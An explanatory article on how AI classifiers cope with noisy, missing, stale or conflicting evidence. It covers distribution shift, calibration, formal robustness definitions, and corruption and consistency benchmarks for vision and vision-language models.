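# Robustness of AI classifiers to degraded or conflicting evidence

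## What does robustness mean when the evidence is poor rather than attacked?

A classifier is a system that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input might be a photograph, blood-test results or a news story; the classes might be animal species, diagnoses, or "true" and "false". A language model choosing from a fixed list of answers is also a classifier. Robustness, in the loosest sense, is a classifier's ability to keep working when its input gets worse.

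Much of the research on robustness concerns adversarial perturbations, which are changes someone makes to an input to cause a classifier to err. Since 2014, a large literature has studied changes to images that people can barely see but that reverse a network's answer. Evidence can also be poor without an attacker, as when rain covers a lens, a clerk leaves a box blank, a record goes out of date, or two witnesses disagree. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers had paid far less attention to these problems, although natural degradation often reduced image classifiers' accuracy by 30 to 40%. It also found few clear formal definitions of robustness outside adversarial research. The networks it reviewed are now old, but the problem with definitions remains, because several are still in use and a classifier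 can satisfy one while failing another.

### Probabilities and calibration

Most classifiers map the evidence x to a probability P(c | x) for every class c, and then answer with the most probable class. The probability of that class is the classifier's confidence. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, distinguish two ways of estimating these probabilities. A discriminative classifier estimates P(c | x) directly. A generative classifier first estimates the joint probability P(c, x), which is how often each class occurs together with each pattern of evidence, and then divides this by P(x) to get P(c | x).

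A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. Formally, P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every value p that it reports. A calibrated classifier isn't necessarily accurate. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration also depends on the population of cases, so a change in the cases can destroy it even if the classifier stays the same.

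### Three ways the world can move

A difference between the data a classifier was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. The usual classification of shifts starts from the two ways of splitting the joint probability of inputs X and classes Y:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which part of the data distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the relation between input and class, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night, when a dog is still a dog but looks different. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the example of training on photographs of dogs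 and testing on drawings of them.

Label shift is a change in the class frequencies P(Y) while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Influenza causes the same cough in January as in June, but far more of the coughing patients have it in January. Suppose a test flags 95% of influenza cases and clears 80% of other coughs. The test is right 81.5% of the time when 10% of patients have influenza, and 87.5% of the time when half of them do. The test itself has not changed, but the share of flagged patients who have influenza rises from 35% to 83%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy changes with class balance even if the classifier does not, so a monitor that tracks the error rate can raise an alarm when only the class frequencies have changed.

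Concept shift, or concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X). A 300,000-euro house may have counted as expensive in 2000 and as cheap now, even on the same street and with the same number of rooms. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen wherever people define the classes relative to some frame of reference. It is also the hardest shift to notice, because in its pure form the inputs look the same as before and only new labels can reveal it.

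The names for these shifts are less settled than the formulas. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* defines label shift as a change in class frequencies with the inputs unchanged. But if P(Y) changes while P(X) stays the same, P(Y | X) must also have changed, which is concept shift under the scheme above. Real cases tend to mix the kinds of shift. When a classifier is moved from one hospital to another, the scanners, the share of sick patients and the diagnostic habits may all change at once.

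### How evidence fails without an attacker

Distribution shift describes populations of inputs, but a classifier handles one input at a time, and a single input can be degraded in several ways. Noise adds random error to a measurement, as when a thermometer reads a degree high or a hand shakes during a scan. Parts of the input can also be missing, as when a form has a blank field or a lorry blocks a road sign. Both reduce the information the input carries about the right answer.

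Evidence can also be poor because it is old. A two-year-old record of someone's address may be legible and may have been accurate when it was made, but if the person has since moved, the correct answer has changed even though the input is the same. Evidence from unfamiliar conditions is a single instance of covariate shift. The input may be sharp, complete and current, but the classifier was not trained on anything like it.

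Checking items of evidence one by one will not reveal a contradiction between them, because two reports can each look sound even when they cannot both be true. ("How should conflicting evidence be combined?" covers rules for weighing such items.) Competent people also sometimes disagree about the right answer, as when two radiologists read the same scan differently. Measuring an error rate requires a right answer to compare with, and in these cases there may not be a single one.

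Drenkow and colleagues also distinguish between a corruption and a shift. Snow in Florida is a rare event within the ordinary distribution of Florida weather, whereas taking a street-sign classifier to another country changes the distribution. Average accuracy can easily hide failures on rare events. If snow appears in 1% of pictures and the classifier gets every one of them wrong, overall accuracy drops by at most one percentage point. Drenkow and colleagues therefore want robustness tests to deliberately increase the frequency of rare conditions, with the results reported separately from ordinary performance.

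### Why resistance to attack does not settle the matter

A classifier that withstands the worst change in a fixed set also withstands every other change in that set, including one drawn at random. But classifiers rarely meet this standard on all inputs, and ordinary failures also cause changes outside the set.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, explain why a common attack-based score, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes, is a poor guide to natural error. A tiny region of wrong answers may lie right beside an input, where an attacker will find it but random noise will seldom reach it. If another input has a much larger region of wrong answers farther away, noise may be just as likely to make it fail. That likelihood depends on the actual noise in the application. For example, a temperature sensor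 may be more erratic in heat than in cold, and a percentage cannot go above 100. Scher and Trügler conclude that no generic score is enough and that someone who knows the application has to model the likely disturbances. Their own method samples those disturbances at random, which limits it to inputs with few features.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021) makes a related argument with a hypothetical medical scanner. One network withstands every crafted change on 80% of scans, but random noise often makes it misclassify the rest. Another withstands 95% of random disturbances overall but is immune to attack on far fewer scans. A hospital that faces no attackers should prefer the second network, but a worst-case score ranks the first higher.

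*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, compared 229 networks across seven image datasets and found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from the most damaging perturbations an algorithm can find, usually improved resistance to random noise as well. In its main example, which used small colour pictures in ten classes and uniform random noise of radius 0.1, a network with standard adversarial training kept its right answers 96.6% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a network trained on random noise and 61.7% for an ordinary network. Training on random noise did not protect against a strong battery of attacks, under which the noise-trained network got no pictures right and the adversarially trained one got 46%.

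Those percentages cover only pictures that each network had classified correctly before the noise was added. On clean pictures, the adversarially trained network was right 83.8% of the time, the noise-trained one 94.2% and the ordinary one 94.9%. Multiplying each network's clean accuracy by its percentage under noise gives a rough overall accuracy under noise, assuming that noise seldom turns a wrong answer right. At radius 0.1, the adversarially trained network leads with about 81%, against 78% for the noise-trained network and 58% for the ordinary one. At radius 0.03, it trails badly, with about 84% against 93% for each of the others. So adversarial training can improve accuracy under heavy noise but reduce it under light noise. Random pixel noise is also the natural failure that most resembles an attack, and the comparison doesn't cover missing parts, stale records or sources that contradict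 each other.

### Four definitions

Write f for the classifier, and let the loss L be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that an average loss is an error rate. Wang and colleagues give the worst-case definition as

worst-case risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(f(X + δ), Y) ]

where Δ is the set of permitted changes and E stands for the average over cases. For each input one finds the most harmful permitted change and scores the classifier on that. An older relative appears in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), which averages over all inputs the size of the smallest change that reverses the answer.

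Their alternative replaces the maximum by a second average:

noise risk = E[ L(f(X′), Y) ], with X′ drawn from p(X′ | X)

Here p(X′ | X) is the distribution of degraded versions of the input X. Ordinary test error is the special case with no degradation. The error under degradation takes little compute to estimate, since one degraded copy of each input is often enough when the test set is large. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of p. Wang and colleagues require only that p give some probability to every disturbance of concern, not that it model future noise exactly. They found that training on somewhat stronger noise than expected generally worked well.

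Neither formula deals with a change in the population. For that one needs a family 𝒬 of test distributions, say one for each hospital or each season, and the strict version reports the worst member:

robustness over 𝒬 = min over Q in 𝒬 of P_Q( f(X) = Y )

One can also report the average over the family, or the drop from a reference distribution. Corruption benchmarks, the subject of "How is robustness to degraded inputs measured?", are families defined by a fixed list of degradations, so how meaningful the result is depends on which degradations are listed. If 𝒬 contains two distributions that give opposite classes to the same inputs, as in an extreme concept shift, no fixed classifier can exceed 50% accuracy on the worse of the two.

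The fourth definition perturbs the model rather than the input. Detavernier and De Bock, at Ghent University, call it robustness quantification, and it applies to one prediction at a time. A trained classifier contains an estimate p of the joint distribution of classes and evidence. That estimate is almost certainly somewhat wrong, because the training data were too few or unrepresentative, or the model was too simple. The method measures how wrong p could be before the prediction would change. It gradually enlarges a neighbourhood of distributions around p until one of them favours a different class, and the neighbourhood's size at that point is the prediction's robustness.

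Their simplest neighbourhood consists of all mixtures (1 − ε)p + εq, where q may be any distribution whatever. The most damaging q puts its whole weight on the runner-up class together with the evidence observed. If d is the joint probability of the predicted class with this evidence minus that of the runner-up, the prediction fails once ε reaches (1 − ε)d, which gives

ε = d / (1 + d)

Suppose classes A and B are equally common and a single reading names the right class 90% of the time. When the reading is "A", the joint probabilities are 0.45 for class A and 0.05 for class B, so the difference d is 0.40 and ε is 0.29. Up to 29% of the model's distribution could be arbitrary and A would still be the best answer. Because d uses joint probabilities, it shrinks when the evidence is rare, so an unusual input gets a low score even when the model strongly favours one class.

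Lassance and De Bock (2026) extended the idea to any classifier that outputs probabilities in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*. With a different measure of distance between distributions, the score becomes (p₁ − p₂)/p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes given the evidence. In the example, that is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.89. They warn that the score can favour overconfident predictions and advise calibrating the model first.

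In their first study, Detavernier and De Bock tested whether the score picks out trustworthy predictions. They used artificial data and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple generative model that treats the features as independent given the class. They trained it on only 25, 50 or 100 examples, from distributions that differed from the test distribution to varying degrees, and then ranked the test cases by robustness or by various measures of uncertainty. The uncertainty rankings got worse as data grew scarcer and the shift larger, while the robustness rankings got considerably worse only in the most extreme combination.

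Results on real data are more mixed. In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) repeated the comparison on fourteen tasks from a public repository without deliberately introducing a shift. They scored each ranking by the average accuracy of the remaining predictions as the least reliable were discarded. On a heart-scan task, entropy, a standard uncertainty measure, scored 0.946, while the robustness score described above scored only 0.574. On a task of predicting whether students pass, entropy scored 0.890 and a version of robustness tailored to naive Bayes scored 0.928. A weighted mixture of the two rankings was the best or a close second on most tasks. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) gives the newest results, which cover eleven datasets and other kinds of neighbourhood. With generative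 forests, a probabilistic form of decision trees, keeping only the most robust tenth of predictions left an accuracy of 90.2 to 90.5%. The three uncertainty measures that need no retraining left about 81.4%, and the best of those that need retraining left 91.7%. The differences were much smaller for naive Bayes, and the paper does not name a winner.

### An unchanged answer and a right one

The definitions differ in what they perturb, and also in what they compare the new answer with. Let x be the original input, x′ its degraded version and c the true class. Wang and colleagues list three notions of failure in circulation:

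- f(x′) ≠ f(x): the answer has changed;
- f(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer is not the true class of the original;
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is not the true class of the degraded input.

A network that gives the same wrong answer to every input never fails the first test. Robustness quantification and Scher and Trügler's measure are both stability measures of this type. Zhang and colleagues call such a network "robustly wrong" and give it no credit, because they count only inputs that it classified correctly to begin with. But this creates another problem, because two networks are then tested on different sets of inputs, as the calculation above showed.

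The second and third tests usually agree for blur or static, because a blurred picture of a dog still shows a dog. They disagree when the correct answer has changed. For example, checking an old address against the one that was correct when the record was made will show no error, even if the person has since moved. The third test is the one users of the answer care about, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is usually impossible to apply because the altered inputs have no labels.

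### The limit that poor evidence sets

Even an ideal classifier makes mistakes. Suppose its probabilities match the true ones exactly. Two patients with identical test results may still have different illnesses, and then no rule that sees only the results can be right about both. The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the evidence given is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[ 1 − max over c of P(c | X) ]

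Degrading the evidence raises this floor. Return to the reading that is right 90% of the time, with A and B equally common, and let a faulty line flip it with probability 0.2 before the classifier receives it. The received reading is right if the original was right and survived, or if it was wrong and the fault happened to correct it:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The best attainable accuracy has fallen from 90% to 74%. A larger network or better training cannot recover the difference, because the reading no longer contains the information. Only further evidence could help. A classifier that scores 73% on these degraded readings is within one point of the best attainable accuracy, while one that scores 80% on clean readings is ten points short of the 90% attainable there, even though its raw accuracy is higher.

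For example, a classifier that learned from clean readings may keep reporting 90% confidence when some readings are flipped. Its answers are still the best available, and it does well on any test of stability, but in 1,000 cases it makes 260 errors where its stated confidence implies 100. Robustness quantification does not expose this fault, because the score is computed from the model's own unrevised distribution. The score stays at 0.29, whereas a distribution that accounted for the flips would give 0.19. The score does show that the best answer has not changed, because the flips amount to a disturbance of 0.18 on the same scale, which is less than 0.29. High robustness guarantees agreement with the ideal classifier over a range of errors in the model, but the ideal classifier may itself be wrong a quarter of the time. This partly explains why robustness and uncertainty work better together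 than alone.

Degraded evidence sometimes changes the best answer. Suppose 80% of cases belong to class A and the rest to class B. With clean readings, B is the better answer to a reading of "B", by a joint probability of 0.18 to 0.08. Once the line flips one reading in five, the probabilities become 0.148 for B and 0.208 for A. The best policy is then to answer A whatever the reading, which is correct 80% of the time, while following the reading is correct 74% of the time. The robustness score for the reading "B" indicates that the answer could change, because it is only 0.09, less than the disturbance of 0.18. A classifier that kept answering B to that reading would count as robust under the first test of failure but would be less accurate than one that switched to A.

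A classifier can do better when it can tell which readings are damaged. In the earlier example with equal classes, suppose the line loses one reading in five and marks it as lost, instead of flipping it. The classifier can use the surviving readings and guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Or it can answer only the cases with a surviving reading, which gives 90% accuracy at a coverage (the share of inputs that get an answer) of 80%. When readings are flipped silently, the classifier can't tell which ones were flipped. Every answer has the same 74% chance of being right, so declining to answer some cases would not improve its accuracy on the rest.

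### Robustness in three parts

When evidence is poor but not hostile, robustness has three components. Accuracy should stay near the limit that the evidence allows. Confidence should fall as the quality of the evidence falls, from 90% to 74% in the example. The classifier should also abstain when even the best answer is too unreliable for the purpose. Each is easy to achieve alone. The overconfident classifier above has the best possible accuracy, the forecaster who always says 30% is calibrated, and a system that never answers makes no errors.

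The first component is the hardest to check because the Bayes error depends on the true distribution in use, which nobody knows. Researchers can estimate it in experiments that add a known degradation to clean data. In the field, they can usually check only the other two components, and doing so requires correct labels for a sample of the cases. The section "Can a classifier tell when its evidence is too poor to decide?" covers how well classifiers abstain in practice. Usage elsewhere is looser. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define reliability as performing the intended function accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under distribution shift, and treat uncertainty as a separate topic. On the argument here, uncertainty belongs in the definition, because 74% accuracy on degraded evidence can be acceptable or dangerous depending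 on the confidence attached to the answers.

European law contains a duty of robustness in similarly general terms. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This covers much more than attacks, and "inconsistencies" is close to contradictory evidence, but the wording is too general to establish which of the definitions above applies. The duty does not apply yet. An amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the obligations for high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms. The National Law Review lists AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these systems. The obligations for high-risk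 AI embedded in products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, lists Articles 9 to 15 among the postponed duties.

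## How is robustness to degraded inputs measured?

The standard tool is the corruption benchmark. Researchers first measure a classifier's accuracy on a set of labelled images. They then apply one defined degradation, such as blur, to every image at several fixed strengths, and score the classifier at each strength against the original labels. Since only the degradation changes, it must be the cause of any loss of accuracy. Each score estimates the noise risk defined in the previous section, for one kind and strength of noise. Repeating the procedure over a list of degradations produces a large table of scores, and much of the disagreement about measurement concerns how to summarise it.

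### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich set the pattern in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They started from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as JPEG compression, each at five strengths. Their summary score compares a classifier with a fixed reference, the early neural network AlexNet. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, restate the calculation for one corruption type c as

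CE(c) = [ sum over strengths s of E_model(c, s) ] / [ sum over strengths s of E_reference(c, s) ]

where E is an error rate. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all corruption types, usually written as a percentage. Suppose the reference errs on 60%, 70% and 80% of pictures at three strengths of fog, and a newer model errs on 30%, 40% and 50%. The newer model's corruption error for fog is 120/210, or 57%. Dividing by the reference keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

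The mCE formula does not include the classifier's error on clean pictures. A model whose error rises from 10% to 30% under fog gets the same score as one whose error rises from 25% to 30%, although fog added 20 points to the first model's error and only five to the second's. A model can therefore get a low mCE by recognizing pictures well in general, without any special resistance to damage. This is a problem for someone trying to find out whether a training method made a model more robust, but not for someone choosing between two models for a foggy road, who only needs to know their error rates in fog.

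### When blur stops being unfamiliar

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar conditions only if they had not trained on similar corruptions. That was a fair assumption for networks trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, but later models trained on huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images, which contain many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar images. They also computed a standard distance between sets of images, based on the features that a neural network extracts. ImageNet-C was at a distance of about 40 from the web collection, while a new set of distortions they designed to be unfamiliar was at about 70.

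A high score on ImageNet-C might reflect a general ability to handle degraded images or only extensive training on blurred ones. Such training is enough if blur is the expected problem, but it gives little reason to expect the same performance on types of damage the benchmark doesn't include.

The replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur even on the web. "Mosaic" rebuilds a picture from tiles, each a different photograph of similar average colour. "Glitched" shifts pieces of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels, and "vertical lines" redraws it in short strokes. Two others cover the object with geometric shapes or with "stickers" cut from other photographs, and "luminance checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes,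 such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 test images. They set the highest strength so that either people or an ordinary vision network would do no better than chance.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 students. The students sat in a darkened booth, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They completed 11,400 trials in total. The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over the five distortion strengths, for the best person on each distortion and for two large vision networks, ViT-H and EVA-G, the best model overall. The last column gives the results for ViT-H after training on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions.

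| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G | ViT-H | ViT-H after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Average | 55.2 | 67.5 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

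Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. EVA-G's lead over the best person comes entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. The best person beat EVA-G on the other three, though a related model, EVA02-L, beat the best person on vertical lines and scored within half a point of the best person on glitched pictures. The time limit also affects the comparison, since a person with a minute to study a mosaic might well do better.

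The models' success with stickers may also overstate how well they recognize partly hidden objects. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify it from what remains of the background. Open water, for example, is good evidence for a boat, but that cue is missing when the boat is on a trailer. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures. On a scale where 0 means no more overlap in errors than chance and 1 means that two observers err on exactly the same images, agreement between models and people reached at most about 0.45.

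The extra training tested how much information the distortions leave in the picture. At the highest strength of vertical lines, it raised ViT-H's accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%. The pictures still contained nearly all the evidence, but the network did not use it before the extra training. The best attainable accuracy on these pictures, the limit discussed in the previous section, must therefore be at least about 90%. The result for stickers is harder to interpret, because ViT-H still missed a third of those pictures after training, and either lost information or imperfect training could explain the errors.

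Li and colleagues tested specialised vision networks such as EVA, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet. They also tested two general-purpose models on a subset of the images. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. All of these models are now old, and both companies have since released several generations of successors, so the scores don't show what current models can do. The distortions have also been public since 2025. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them, but newer models may still have been trained on them because they are on the web.

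### How much of the answer comes from the picture?

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in text. It can sometimes answer correctly without using the picture, because the question reveals the answer or general knowledge is enough. Blurring the picture then doesn't make the answer worse, so the model looks robust even though it didn't use the picture.

Saxena and colleagues deal with this by also asking every question without the picture. They tested 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The benchmark has 42 corruptions at three strengths and seven on-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 corrupted settings. They drew 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests visual perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests professional-level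 knowledge and reasoning with the help of a picture.

They define two measures:

visual gain = accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy with no pictures

relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean pictures − accuracy with corrupted pictures) / visual gain × 100%

At a relative corruption error of 100%, the model performs no better with the corrupted image than with no image. Above 100%, it would perform better without the image.

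InternVL3.5-4B, for example, answers 86.3% of MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures. Its visual gain is 44.9 points, so it must get 41.4% right with no picture. Its relative corruption error averages 7.7% over the 133 settings. Multiplying this by the visual gain gives an average loss of 3.5 points and a mean accuracy of about 82.8%, which alone would suggest that the model is robust.

In the worst setting, however, the same model's accuracy falls by 30.5 points to 55.8%, and it loses 68% of what the pictures had contributed. In 13 of the 133 settings, it loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Among the mild settings, the largest drop is 10.8 points, and 64% of them lower accuracy by one point or less. If a company's software resizes every picture in a way that the model handles badly, the average is irrelevant because the worst case has become the normal one.

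On MMMU-Pro, the same model scores 37.3% and has a visual gain of only 12.3 points. The corruptions lower its score by only 1.4 points on average, yet its relative corruption error is higher, at 11.6%, because the pictures added so little to its score. The measure becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B has a gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro and an average relative corruption error of −6.8%, so corruption slightly improved its answers. Saxena and colleagues take this to confirm that the model relies little on the pictures. The improvement is about 0.5 points, or two or three questions out of 532, which could easily be chance.

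Different summary scores can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-8B has a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than Molmo2-8B, 70.8% against 78.2%, so Qwen looks more robust. But corruption lowers Qwen's accuracy by an average of 2.5 points and Molmo's by only 2.1. Qwen has the better mCE because its accuracy on clean inputs is higher, 90.2% against 88.4%.

### Damage that looks mild and costs a lot

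In benchmarks that grade corruptions by strength, a picture that looks worse to people is not always harder for a model, and Saxena and colleagues found many such cases. Averaged over nine of the models, strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through frosted glass, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling, which recomputes the picture's pixels at a different resolution, and from elastic distortion, which bends the image. Saxena and colleagues suggest the cause is that most of these models cut a picture into small patches, and darkening leaves the arrangement within each patch intact while bending and resampling disturb it. They did not test this hypothesis directly.

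Glass blur also did more damage at its lowest strength than at its highest. Saxena and colleagues count any such reversal as a violation of the expected order, even if the difference is a single question, so some of the violations they report are probably noise. The glass blur reversal is less likely to be noise because it appeared in both question sets. It may reflect a real weakness of the models, or the damage from the three settings may not increase in the order their names imply.

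Some of the on-off changes can also change the correct answer. Turning pictures upside down lowered MMBench scores by an average of 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1 and mirroring them by 6.9. Saxena and colleagues call the first two catastrophic, but they keep the question and the original answer fixed. If the question is which person stands on the left, mirroring the picture changes the right answer, and a model that describes the new picture correctly loses the point. Inverting the colours can likewise change the answer to a question about the colour of a car. This is the old-address problem from the previous section. Without a breakdown by type of question, we can't tell how much of the 10-point drops comes from model errors and how much from outdated labels.

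### Following each image through the damage

Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly when they are clean and 78 when they are blurred. Blur may have made two correct answers wrong and changed nothing else, or it may have made 12 correct answers wrong and, by luck, corrected ten others. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the classifier is much less stable in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires a paired evaluation, which compares the clean and degraded predictions for each image.

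Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, sort the possible outcomes for an image into five:

- harmful flip: right when clean, wrong when degraded;
- correction: wrong when clean, right when degraded;
- persistent error: the same wrong answer both times;
- changed error: a different wrong answer each time;
- retained correctness: right both times.

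The fall in accuracy equals the share of harmful flips minus the share of corrections. The other three outcomes don't affect it. The share of answers that change is the sum of the shares of harmful flips, corrections and changed errors.

Even these five counts can miss something important when a classifier may withhold an answer. Wei and colleagues show this with two images of the same class and a rule that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 (the section "Can a classifier tell when its evidence is too poor to decide?" covers such thresholds). When the images are clean, the classifier gives the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so both answers are right, but the rule accepts only the first. When the images are degraded, those probabilities fall to 0.6 and 0.2. The first answer is still right, but its confidence is now too low for the rule to accept. For the second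 image, the classifier gives a wrong class a probability of 0.8, so the rule accepts the error.

Each image's original and degraded results must be linked to show what happened to the answer that the rule accepted at first. If the 0.9 became 0.6, a usable right answer was withheld, which is a nuisance, but if it became 0.2, the answer turned into a confident mistake. Both cases have one harmful flip and one retained right answer, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both, so these figures can't distinguish them.

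Wei and colleagues also worked out mathematically how much each kind of summary narrows the possibilities when both sets of predictions have been kept but the links between them have been lost. The number of images in each class that the classifier got right both times is enough to bound how many right answers drop below the threshold, and the full five-way count does not tighten that bound. The five-way count can help to bound how many accepted right answers became accepted errors. It did so in 195 of the 450 combinations of model and condition they examined, though often a range of values remained possible. Keeping the record for each image avoids the problem and takes almost no extra effort.

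### Consistency without any damage

Comparing one clean run with one degraded run assumes that the classifier would repeat its answer if nothing changed. Language models often generate answers with some randomness, so this assumption can fail. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of picture right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. Two runs on the same clean pictures will then show about 9% harmful flips and 9% corrections. A paired test of such a model needs repeated clean runs as a baseline.

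The most direct measurement of this kind for current frontier models is Google's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly in all four attempts, for 16 right answers in all.

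The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but passed an average of 85.8% of the families. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

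The gap between the two scores is smaller than independent errors would produce. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. The leaders do so 85.8% of the time, which shows that their mistakes cluster. They get most families entirely right and fail repeatedly on a few. This is better for users than scattered errors, provided they can find out which questions the models answer unreliably.

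Many of those questions are visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths and 23% from miscounting objects, the two largest groups. Counting was the weakest ability in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate visual perception test of models including the slightly older GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy on its counting questions ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%.

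The choice of questions largely explains why scores are 97% on one test of simple perception and under 28% on part of another. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The 85.8% is therefore a score on questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and everyday reliability should be higher. Four people answered each original question, and Faisal gives their average as 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-try scores. To compare consistency fairly, people would need to answer all 16 versions too.

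*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model can be unreliable even on undegraded inputs. The paper doesn't test degraded inputs, so it cannot show how noise or blur affects these models.

### What synthetic damage can establish

Synthetic corruption allows controlled comparisons, so researchers can show that one kind of blur, and nothing else, lowered a model's score by eight points. It is also inexpensive, and others can repeat the test exactly if they have the same settings and random seeds. It is therefore well suited to finding weaknesses and comparing two versions of a system before release.

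An average over 133 settings gives each the same weight, regardless of how often that kind of damage occurs in use. A camera in a warehouse, for example, may be exposed to dust every day and never to snow. Someone who knows the application therefore has to choose the weights, as Scher and Trügler argued for the case of random noise.

Forced choice is another limit. Li and colleagues required every answer to be one of the 16 classes, so they instructed GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give their best guess even when the models recognised nothing. This makes accuracies easy to compare, but it doesn't measure the other two components of robustness, falling confidence and abstention.

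Wei and colleagues tested, in one setting, whether synthetic damage predicts real damage. They used photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed on paper and then photographed again under many camera and lighting conditions. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images that it classified correctly when clean and applied 18 synthetic degradations to them. They then ranked the images by the average probability that the classifier still gave to the right class, treating images with lower averages as riskier.

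Under mild conditions, the 20% of images that the synthetic tests ranked as riskiest contained 67% of the failures on re-photographed screens and 45% of those on prints. A random 20% of images would contain about 20% of the failures. A simpler ranking, by the classifier's confidence in the clean image, found 58% and 36%. The synthetic tests therefore found about nine percentage points more of the failures but required 18 extra runs per image, which is worthwhile if physical tests are expensive.

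The information was specific to each image. When Wei and colleagues gave images the scores of other images from the same class, most of the benefit disappeared. On screens, the probability that a failing image ranked as riskier than a surviving one fell from about 85% to 55%, where random ranking would give 50%. Synthetic corruption seems to pick out images that are inherently fragile, perhaps because the object is small or half hidden, and these also tend to fail under real damage.

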